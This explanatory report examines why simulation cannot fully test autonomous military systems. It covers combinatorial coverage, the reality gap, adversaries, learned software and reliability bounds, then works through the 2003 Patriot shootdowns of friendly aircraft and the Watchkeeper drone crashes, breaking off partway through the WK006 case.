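# Verifying and Validating Autonomous Military Systems That Simulation Cannot Cover

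## Why simulation cannot cover what an autonomous military system will do

Armed forces verify and validate equipment before they field it. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Testers can measure a crewed vehicle across a range of conditions and trust a trained driver to notice and adjust to what the tests left out. An autonomous system senses, decides and acts without a person in continuous control, so testers also have to examine how the system itself notices and adjusts.

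Simulation looks like the obvious remedy, because a computer can put a vehicle through a snowstorm, an ambush and a broken sensor in one afternoon without hurting anybody. It helps a great deal, but it leaves most of what an autonomous military system may meet untested. There are four separate reasons: the number of possible combinations, the difference between a simulated world and the real one, an enemy who picks the conditions, and learned software that follows no physical law from which a tester could work out the untested cases. Much of the official thinking on the subject is in the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which offers advice to government test teams. (The department, or the Pentagon for short, also goes by the name Department of War, which the Trump administration gave it.)

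### One truck and the terms of testing

An army might want an uncrewed truck to carry water and ammunition over thirty kilometres of road and track to a forward position. The truck has cameras, a laser scanner, a satellite-navigation receiver and a radio link to an operator who supervises several trucks at once. A written requirement might state that, at speeds up to 40 kilometres an hour, the truck must stop at least five metres short of a person standing in its path. Testers verify that the truck meets this requirement by driving it at dummies and measuring the distance. To validate the truck, they have to find out whether the unit at the forward position gets its water at night, in rain, with refugees on the road. A truck can pass verification and still fail validation, since one that brakes for every overhanging branch would satisfy the requirement about people but might never arrive.

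The Department of Defense defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. This definition covers a wide range of machines, not all of them hard to test. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, distinguish automation from autonomy by what the machine does internally. A lift or a thermostat reads a few numbers and follows a fixed policy. An autonomous agent has to interpret its surroundings, keep a model of them up to date, choose among goals that may conflict, plan its actions and revise its stored knowledge. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that works for the Pentagon, give the example of anti-lock brakes in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*. These brakes compare a simple sensor reading with a threshold,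 and ordinary testing handles them well. The new problem in testing the truck therefore comes from the software that classifies a shape on the track as a person and then selects whether to wait or drive round, rather than from the brakes.

The truck's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which the army intends it to work: temperatures, surfaces, speeds, visibility, traffic and enemy action. Coverage is how much of that envelope the tests have sampled. The Department of Defense warns against confusing this with code coverage, the share of source code that runs during a test. A week of trials on a dry road in June could run every line of the truck's code without showing testers how the truck would perform in February. Repeating one trial a thousand times measures how much the truck's performance varies under fixed conditions, but leaves the rest of the envelope untested.

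A handoff is the transfer of control or decision authority between operator and machine. If the truck reaches a flooded ford and asks the operator to drive, that is one handoff, and the operator returning control on the far bank is another. Either handoff can fail even when the truck and the operator each perform well alone, so testing the truck by itself does not test the handoff. Sifakis and Harel, writing about cars whose drivers supervise an autopilot, consider the arrangement very risky. A person asked for help needs enough information and time to understand the situation, and a person who overrides the machine needs the vehicle to be in a state they can control immediately.

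### How testers use simulation

The fastest kind of simulation uses, at most, the vehicle's real software and simulates everything else. A computer generates the road, the weather, the traffic and the truck's sensor readings, and runs the scene faster than real time. The Department of Defense wants testers to use the exact software of the real vehicle where practical. These simulations need no people and can run all night on many processors.

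Processor-in-the-loop testing checks whether decisions arrive soon enough. It slows the simulation to real time and runs the software on the computer, memory and network that the truck will carry. At 40 kilometres an hour the truck travels about five and a half metres in half a second, so a correct decision to brake that comes half a second late uses up the whole five-metre margin.

Testers can put a person in the loop by connecting the same apparatus to an operator's station, which lets them test the handoff. They can flood the simulated ford, delay the video by a second and watch what the operator does. They can also learn whether the operator trusts the truck more or less than its performance deserves. Tests come closer still to real use when a live truck drives on a test range while computers supply it with simulated threats.

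Each of these steps towards realism makes testing slower. The Department of Defense describes a trade-off between completeness and accuracy, in which a method can examine huge numbers of circumstances only by making simplifying assumptions, while the most accurate trials, with real users in realistic exercises, are slow, expensive and few.

### The number of combinations

The Department of Defense lists many factors that may affect an autonomous system. Weather alone includes temperature, humidity, cloud, rain, wind, light and the angle of the sun. Terrain includes vegetation, buildings, slope, surface hardness, snow and colour. The list also includes bystanders, animals, radio traffic, friendly units and the enemy, all of which can vary in number, distance and timing. The department estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily form "billions to trillions" of combinations.

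A small sum shows how little it takes to get there. Give the truck 20 factors and let each have only 4 levels, so that rain, for instance, is absent, light, heavy or freezing. The number of distinct cases is

4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776,

or about 1.1 trillion. At a million simulated runs a day, going through them once would take about 1.1 million days, some 3,000 years. Faster computers help less than one might hope, because the count grows by multiplication. Five more factors at 4 levels multiply it by 1,024 and bring the time to about 3 million years. Even this understates the problem, since real temperatures do not come in four levels and the order of events matters. An enemy with 4 choices at each of 10 moments on the journey can produce about a million different journeys for every one of the 1.1 trillion cases.

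If each scenario lasts ten minutes and the simulator runs it in six seconds, a hundred times faster than real time, the 1.1 trillion cases would take ten thousand processors about 21 years. To finish in useful time, testers would have to shorten or simplify every scenario, which would reduce accuracy. The Department of Defense also acknowledges, in its discussion of technical limits, that some decision software runs properly only in real time, so speeding it up makes the simulation less realistic. Elsewhere in the guidebook, however, the department credits faster-than-real-time simulation with examining trillions of scenarios, and even presents simulation as a way to address all operational conditions and edge cases.

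Testers cannot speed up a human operator, so a twenty-minute trial takes twenty minutes. A hundred operators, each completing 24 trials in an eight-hour day, would complete 2,400 trials a day and need more than a million years for the 1.1 trillion cases. The handoff also adds its own factors: how long ago the operator last looked at this truck, how many other trucks are waiting, what the screen shows, and how delayed the video is. Sparrow and colleagues use the term "state space" for the set of all combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions, and they find that it grows even faster when human and machine share the work of perceiving, reasoning and choosing.

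Testers usually choose which cases to run using design of experiments, a branch of statistics for selecting a small number of test points that yield as much information as possible. For example, 20 factors with four levels each form 190 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 3,040 combinations to test. Each run covers 190 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover them all. Testers who rely on so few runs assume that one or two factors at a time account for most of the system's behaviour and that the behaviour changes smoothly from one test point to the next.

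Sparrow and colleagues argue that this belief is unjustified for autonomous systems because their state space is too complex and nonlinear for design of experiments to guarantee adequate coverage. The truck might fail only when low sun, a wet road, a red tarpaulin and a crowd of pedestrians occur together, and a test plan that includes every pair of conditions can still miss that combination. Random sampling does not solve the problem either, because a fair sample requires knowing how often each combination will occur in use. For autonomous systems, nobody is likely to know this, even without an adversary.

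Their argument is about guarantees, and it allows for designed experiments to make good use of a limited number of trials. The Department of Defense requires scientific test design for its systems and considers coverage the most important problem that such design can address. Testers will learn more per run from a well-designed programme than from a haphazard one, but they still cannot say how the truck will behave in the cases they left out.

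### The reality gap

Even if a computer could run every case, the results would still describe a simulated truck. The reality gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the world. The Department of Defense attributes it to real-world uncertainties, interactions and behaviour by other agents that the simulated environment leaves out. Some of the technical problems are mundane. For example, Unity and Unreal Engine, two game engines also used as simulators, handle rotation in space differently, which makes them harder to connect to other equipment. Modelling motion and force accurately also takes computing time, so engineers give up some accuracy for speed, most of all on complex terrain or with many vehicles at once. For the truck, this means that mud and loose gravel are among the first things to be modelled less accurately.

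Industrial simulators are often derived from game platforms, and Sifakis and Harel observe that these favour a realistic look over the precise underlying model a program needs to check whether the vehicle followed its rules. They also reject a common argument from the car industry, that a low enough risk per simulated mile comes close to a guarantee of safety. Some simulated miles are more effective tests than others, and the risk figure means little without an explanation of how simulated miles relate to real ones.

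Simulation can miss problems even in a fairly contained system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a service vehicle for removing orbital debris, with a camera, a robotic arm and a gripper. Its software had to find a suitable grasping point on an object, seize it and draw it closer without a collision. The engineers wrote 20 requirements, covering matters such as the location of contact and the force of the grip, and ran experiments both in simulation and on a physical testbed. Requirements that appeared satisfactory in simulation proved a poor fit for the limits of the physical hardware. Another case, nearer to military conditions, is an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables by sonar, with ocean currents, limited communications and no satellite navigation. Its engineers only partly know the dynamics of its surroundings,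 and a simulator cannot reproduce forces that nobody has characterised.

The accepted remedy is to compare the simulator with live trials and correct it where they disagree. The Department of Defense recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as the averages. This works only for conditions the live trials cover. Engineers can drive the real truck on wet gravel and use the results to correct the simulated gravel. They cannot readily drive it through an artillery barrage or a panicked crowd. Testers depend most on the simulator in such conditions, but they have little live data to check it against.

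### An enemy who chooses the conditions

An enemy looks for an autonomous truck's weaknesses and creates conditions that expose them, whereas rain and mud occur regardless of those weaknesses.

A low failure rate across randomly drawn cases therefore may not hold when an enemy chooses the cases. Suppose the truck fails in one case in a billion, or about 1,100 of the 1.1 trillion. A million random runs would almost certainly find none of them. But an enemy who discovers one, and can reproduce it at the roadside, can make the truck fail on every journey.

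The Department of Defense gives the example of a vision component that triggers a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, rather than recognising stop signs. On a test track, testers could mistake this fault for caution, but in war a strip of red cloth might halt a convoy. Whereas human drivers make different mistakes from one another, Sparrow and colleagues expect machines with the same design and training to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same moment across a whole force.

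To simulate an opponent, programmers have to know what it would do. The Department of Defense concedes that realistic data on how adversaries would behave in a future conflict are unavailable, and that adversaries conceal their plans and tactics and mislead US observers. A simulated enemy can combine the moves its programmers supply in ways they did not foresee, but it cannot use a jammer or decoy they have never heard of.

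A country's own forces also change the conditions in which a system operates. American engineers designed the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, for static targets such as buildings. The Department of Defense reports that operators later developed techniques for hitting moving vehicles with it. An army that buys an autonomous truck to carry water may be using it a year later to carry the wounded, on routes and at hours that the test plan did not include.

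### Learned software and the space between test points

Engineers have long tested systems at a few points and used physical laws to infer the rest. On a given surface, for example, a vehicle's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed, so testers who have measured it at 20 and 40 kilometres an hour can estimate the distance at 30 with some confidence.

Machine-learned components have no such law. They get their behaviour from examples, and the patterns they use depend on the training data as well as on the design and the code. The Department of Defense notes that such a component may have no underlying physics model that consistently predicts its outputs, so only comprehensive tests of the whole system will characterise its performance. If the truck's detector finds a kneeling soldier at noon and at dusk, no law supports the conclusion that it will also find him at four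 in the afternoon.

The trillion cases would be easier to cover if the result of one case also applied to similar cases. Sifakis and Harel discuss metamorphic testing, which tries to make this possible. Testers define relations between scenarios such that related scenarios should satisfy the same properties, then run one scenario from each group. This can drastically reduce the number of runs, but somebody has to justify the grouping. That is difficult with a learned component, because two scenes that look alike to an engineer may differ in a detail that affects the component's output.

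Learned software also makes failures harder to explain. If the truck runs into a fence, its sensors may have missed the fence, or its software may have misjudged the distance or chosen a bad path despite having correct information. Sparrow and colleagues maintain that tests of outward behaviour cannot show which of these happened, and they call for instruments that record the internal steps. Without them, engineers may repair the wrong part. Software that keeps learning in service is not yet widespread, but the Department of Defense describes test results for it as only a snapshot.

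### What failure-free hours can show

Testers who cannot cover the envelope might try to show that the remaining risk is small by running the truck for a long time without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing this would take. Their basic model assumes that each trial fails independently with the same probability *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

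A bound on *p* follows in a few lines. Ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became a surprise, and take "surprise" to mean a chance of 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. When each hour of driving counts as one trial, testers need about 300,000 hours without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an autonomous truck fails less than once in 100,000 hours.

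| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours | One truck, day and night | A hundred trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

One failure during testing raises the required 300,000 hours to about 474,000. Strictly speaking, a change to the software restarts the count, because the failure-free hours were run on the old version.

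Butler and Finelli consider stricter targets, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. They calculate that testing to this target would take an expected time of more than a million years with one specimen, and 114 years with ten thousand. They also examine two ways of saving time. Engineers can repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, six repairs brought one program's failure probability below one in a thousand inputs. On that experiment's data, this method required removing 23 faults in all, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testers can also run the trials faster than real time. If a trial takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month could meet the target after 16 days of testing. A flight-control computer that reads its sensors ten times a second would still need over a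 million years, and the truck's perception software works at a similar pace.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the dependability required of software in the most critical roles is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. The target of one failure in 100,000 hours is far less demanding than the targets in this literature. Butler and Finelli would class it as moderate reliability, and a rich army with a hundred trucks could accumulate the required hours in four months.

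Failure-free test hours put a bound on a system's failure rate only if the trials are independent, the failure rate is constant, and the tests resemble use. Trials are not independent when a hundred trucks circle the same track in the same weather, and a failure rate is not constant if it depends on what the enemy has most recently discovered. The value of simulation depends on the third assumption. A thousand processors, each running a hundred times faster than real time, could log 300,000 simulated hours in three hours. If no failures occurred, those hours would bound the failure rate of the simulated truck in the simulated world, under the mix of conditions the testers chose. To apply that bound to the real truck, testers would also have to show that the simulator behaves like the world and that the mix resembles the coming war, and they could not show either by running more simulated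 hours.

### Why testers simulate anyway

Sifakis and Harel accept most of these difficulties and still hold that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to validate an entire autonomous system. Sparrow and colleagues deny that sampling can cover the state space, but they call simulation essential. Simulation can be essential without covering the state space because finding a fault is much easier than proving that there are none. One bad run is far more informative than a million clean ones because it gives engineers something definite to investigate. If the real truck shares the fault, they have found it by using some computing time instead of wrecking a truck. If it does not, they have found an error in the simulator.

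The Department of Defense bases its recommended test process on this difference in cost. Testers first run large batches of cheap simulations on single components, such as a camera and the detector that uses its images. The results show where the component plainly fails and where it easily succeeds, so testers save the expensive live trials for the uncertain conditions in between. If a live trial contradicts the simulation, the cause is usually an assumption in the model, which the engineers correct before they repeat the batch and add more components. Components that work separately may still fail together, and the department cautions that even integration tests will not reveal every such failure. Search methods that steer a simulator towards failures also help, as does runtime assurance, in which a simpler monitor switches the vehicle to a safe backup when it nears a limit.

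Since no single method yields enough evidence, both the Department of Defense and Sparrow and colleagues recommend an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or effective for a stated use. Sparrow and colleagues cite munitions as a precedent. Armed forces accept systems that contain explosives after analysts estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure at below one in a million or one in ten million, although no feasible number of trials could establish those figures. These analysts can use well-understood chemistry and physics to reason about trials that nobody ran, but people writing an assurance case for learned software have to find a substitute for that science.

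## Patriot missile batteries shoot down friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the three people aboard them. The system classified flying objects by criteria that programmers had written, so these accidents did not involve learned software. The army had already been using Patriot for 19 years.

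### How a battery classifies a track and who decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van where two soldiers conduct the engagement. The radar tracks each object in the sky, and the computer classifies the object by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. The computer may classify it as an aircraft, a tactical ballistic missile (a short-range rocket aimed at troops or bases) or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal and so threatens the battery itself.

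The computer also uses "identification friend or foe", or IFF. The battery sends a radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted form called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. A valid reply marks a track as friendly. The computer treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, although a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not reply either.

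In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in army air defence, describes Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. Switching to automatic mode therefore hands the machine authority to fire, and the crew has to act to take it back. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence the computer's engagement logic.

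Engineers had adapted that logic from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and tracks are easier to misread. When the army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley recalls that the army came home overconfident and began to rely on automatic mode.

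### The Tornado, 23 March

The fullest account of the first shooting is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot battery's main task was to protect ground troops from missiles, but it could also fire in self-defence. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. It had a working Mode 4 interrogator but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry thought the poor communications might have contributed to the codes not being loaded.

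The Tornado's Mode 4 equipment also had a fault. Ground crew had checked it before engine start and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft replied to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, and some such failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times and found them correctly set.

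At 2.48 a.m. local time the Tornado, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres). Its flight profile now met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the battery crew's display showed one coming straight at them. An IFF interrogation of the track brought no reply. The crew fired a Patriot missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

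The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The longer figure has better support, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The two figures may also measure different intervals. In either case, the crew had only the symbol on their display, the lack of a reply to their identification query, and a poor communications link to anyone with a wider view. If they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

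Neither source reports a change of mode just before the launch. The ministry describes the crew as choosing to fire, which suggests that a person consented, while Hawley traces the accident to the army's earlier move to automatic operation. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, and found no negligence.

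### The F/A-18, 2 April

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a battery fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. Hawley explains that the system could then engage a track only after someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on Central Command's summary of its investigation. One battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the air-defence command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending.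 Each report made the crews at the other sites more confident that the aircraft was a missile. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference had produced a false track and there was no ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer missile that steers itself into its target using its own seeker. The seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

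The two versions differ on whether the operators misread the aircraft or a false track, and on whether anyone meant to launch. Hawley's is more specific, and he had read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system. The public summary does not explain the misidentification. No public source gives the number of seconds the tactical director had. He could consult other stations, but they were reporting the same error. An army board later decided that the evidence after launch had been enough to abort the missile, and recommended reprimanding him. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

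### What testing could have found

Testing could have exposed some of the causes without a war or a crew. The British inquiry found the criteria for anti-radiation missiles very broad, because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide rather than on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. Testers could have simulated approaches at those speeds and heights, with the IFF reply switched off, and counted how many the computer classified as missiles. A bench test that cut power to the Tornado's IFF equipment in different ways could have revealed the missing cockpit warning.

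Other faults were already known. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but that developers did not fully correct the problem and operator training never covered it. The army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors and never tested whether they could. It treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of the system's performance, and its assessments relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews.

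The missing radio equipment and the unloaded codes came from a hurried deployment, and a normal test, with everything delivered and connected, would have left them out. Traffic was another difference. The Defense Science Board counts about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units, and puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Two shootings in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. If testers had flown 1,000 friendly sorties near Patriot batteries at that same risk, their chance of seeing even one shooting would have been

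1 − (1 − 1/20,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent. Measured against launches instead of flights, the record looks far worse. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, of which two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Testers who wanted to see this failure would have had to go looking for the conditions that provoke it, such as a silent aircraft descending towards an isolated battery.

The standby arrangement fell between these two groups of causes. Commanders introduced it during the ten days between the shootings, so no test before the war could have covered it. But a short rehearsal with a real tactical director and the actual software might well have shown that an order to go to "ready" would cause the system to fire.

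### Whether a veto makes the system safe

According to Hawley, air-defence systems such as Patriot had operated for roughly twenty years under a requirement for "positive human control", similar to current US policy on autonomous weapons. Nobody had defined the requirement clearly, and he says that officials and developers would claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the console. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines it more strictly, requiring that the decision to shoot or not to shoot come from conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the machine's recommendation.

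By that definition, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little real control. To overrule the computer they needed a reason to think it wrong, and nearly everything they could see came from the computer. IFF, the one separate check, failed in a way that supported the computer's mistake. The Ministry of Defence also found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew actively consented to the launch, as the ministry's account suggests, then even a rule requiring consent, which is stricter than one allowing a veto, failed to protect the aircraft.

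The F/A-18 case involved more people, but they did not prevent the shootdown. If three stations each mistook a harmless track for a missile one time in a hundred, and their errors were independent, all three would make the mistake together only one time in a million. But stations that use the same kind of radar and software and pass each other reports can all be wrong almost as often as one of them is. The tactical director therefore had much weaker evidence of a missile than the stations' agreement suggested. According to Hawley, the director also did not realise that his order would cause a launch, so he could not veto it.

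Boredom further weakens the crew's veto. After the shootings, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which designers automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better than a person, then rely on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. Laboratory experiments in which people monitor automation and take over from it find similar weaknesses. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

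A veto can still be useful. The British inquiry thought that a crew with a better view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, and a short delay would probably have saved it. But these benefits depend on communications, time and training, and testers can measure them only by presenting real crews with false alarms and counting how many the crews catch.

### The case for automatic engagement

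Slower control also has risks. In 1991 a Scud caused casualties at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot battery failed to stop it. The US General Accounting Office found that a software problem was responsible (cited in Ding 2024, *Texas National Security Review*). In 2003 Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. Despite his criticism, Hawley holds that people could not have managed the details of such interceptions and that a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot.

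This is a good argument for automatic engagement of ballistic missiles, though nobody tested how a manually controlled battery would have handled the 2003 attacks. It applies less well to the Tornado, which the computer had misclassified as an anti-radiation missile and which the battery's crew had perhaps a minute to consider. The ratio of friendly to enemy objects also matters. If the system raised a false alarm on one friendly flight in 10,000, it would raise about four over 41,000 flights. Alongside nine real missiles, nearly a third of all alarms would be false. With 900 real missiles and the same traffic, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. A crew trained to trust every alarm would therefore do well against 900 missiles but badly against nine. The Defense Science Board did not make this calculation but reached a similar judgement, finding that Patriot's largely automatic operation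 suited heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to Iraq.

### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Getting that approval often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile. Patriot fired nothing more during the invasion, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in force.

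The British commander who reviewed the inquiry called for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning that covers every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that the recommendations were being implemented. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, improve the links between air-defence systems and give operators more control over what a battery does.

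The US Army added oversight to its firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. It also wrote a software upgrade and tried out a new coordination centre at battalion level, so that a decision to fire would no longer rest on two people in a van. Hawley took part in the operational test of this upgrade, and soldiers trained for it from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Crews completed the training events without reaching the required standard, and testers rewrote parts of the script to work around the crews' weaknesses. Shootings of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Hawley's team was heavily pressured to support releasing the software anyway, on the promise of later repairs. The army's independent evaluator could require a plan to correct faulty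 equipment, but judged that it could not require one for faulty training.

By 2017 the army still had not substantially lengthened Patriot training, and its personnel system moved operators on before they became fully proficient. Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

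## The Watchkeeper drone crashes, 2014 to 2018

Watchkeeper is a British Army reconnaissance drone that takes off and lands automatically while a crew supervises it from the ground. Forces News reported that five of the fleet's 54 aircraft were wrecked in crashes. Two of these, WK031 and WK006, crashed shortly after their flight computers recorded a landing while the aircraft were still in the air. WK050 crashed after its computer failed to record that it had landed.

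A Watchkeeper crew could overrule the computer's safety checks by setting a "master override", which makes the aircraft continue with a landing it would otherwise abandon. The crews of both WK031 and WK006 had set it.

### How the computer detects a landing

Watchkeeper's crew send commands such as "land" or "abort", and the onboard flight computer moves the control surfaces. The Defence Safety Authority's *Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the report of a military inquiry, describes the landing sequence. At the "connect point", the last waypoint on the route home, the computer lowers the flaps and switches on two laser altimeters, which measure height by reflecting light off the ground. The aircraft descends at 3 degrees until it is 7 metres above the runway, then at 1.5 degrees. At 1 metre the computer opens a "ground touch window", a short period in which it can register a touchdown.

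A prototype had a mechanical switch on its main landing gear for this purpose. Such switches had sometimes failed on the Hermes 450, the drone from which Watchkeeper derives, and rough airstrips were likely to damage them. The main contractor, Thales UK, therefore replaced the switch with a calculation:

*G* = *a* − *q*

Here *a* is the load on the airframe above normal gravity, in metres per second squared, and *q* is the rate at which the nose is rising, in degrees per second. The computer registers a touchdown if *G* stays above 7 for a tenth of a second while the window is open. In a real landing the runway pushes the wheels up, so *a* is positive, and the nose drops, so *q* is negative. Both effects increase *G*. But a sharp enough dip in the air can also raise *G* above 7. If the nose drops at 12 degrees per second while the load falls 4 metres per second squared below normal, *G* is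 −4 + 12 = 8.

After registering a touchdown, the computer checks for a bounce. Once the readings settle, it records the aircraft as on the ground and moves the tail surfaces to press the nose wheel onto the runway for steering. In the air, the same tail movement causes a dive. The nose wheel has a mechanical switch that keeps the laser and radar off while the aircraft is on the ground, but the computer does not use it to detect a landing.

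### What the override switches off

The inquiry lists 20 conditions that make the computer abandon a landing, including a failed sensor, a large deviation from the glide path and disagreement between the altimeters. Two others are ground proximity, when the aircraft seems too low early in the approach, and a timeout, when the ground touch window opens but the aircraft is not rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the first low altimeter reading. After any abort, the aircraft climbs away and the computer resets its record to "in air".

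The crew can override 12 of these 20 conditions individually. The software had swapped two of the overrides, so a crew who wanted to suppress false ground-proximity aborts had to select "altitude deviation". Master override suppresses all 20 conditions, so the computer no longer starts an abort, though the crew can still order one.

Master override can also change when the window opens. If the altimeters fail or disagree late in the approach, the computer ignores both and opens the window at 20 metres instead of 1 metre, to allow for errors in GPS height. At the normal approach speed of about 55 knots, the aircraft takes roughly 18 seconds to descend from 20 metres and less than a second and a half to descend the last metre. During those extra seconds, a gust or a correction to the flight path could produce a false touchdown.

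### WK031, October 2014

On 16 October 2014 a civilian crew were landing WK031 at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. They worked for UAV Tactical Systems, the joint venture between Thales and the Israeli company Elbit that makes the aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. FlightGlobal reports that the crew took precautions because of the weather, and that these caused the computer to register a landing while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet (3 to 5 metres) up. The aircraft pitched nose-down into the ground and was a write-off.

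The Defence Safety Authority traces the loss to the computer registering a false touchdown in a window that had opened at 20 metres. Under the written specification, the window opens that high only when the crew have set master override and the altimeters have failed or disagree. The override therefore contributed to the loss by giving the computer more time to register a false touchdown and by suppressing the timeout that might have ended the landing afterwards.

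In February 2015 the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator, issued safety advice about the accident. The army resumed flying Watchkeeper in March. At a meeting later that month, Thales recommended using master override when flying another circuit would increase the risk to life.

### WK006, November 2015

On 2 November 2015 an army crew flew WK006 from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire on a training flight in fog. When they brought it back that afternoon, the cloud base was below 100 feet and visibility was 200 metres. The ground radar that normally guides the landing had stopped working, so the aircraft had to rely on GPS. The crew selected the altitude-deviation override, following their reference cards for low cloud.

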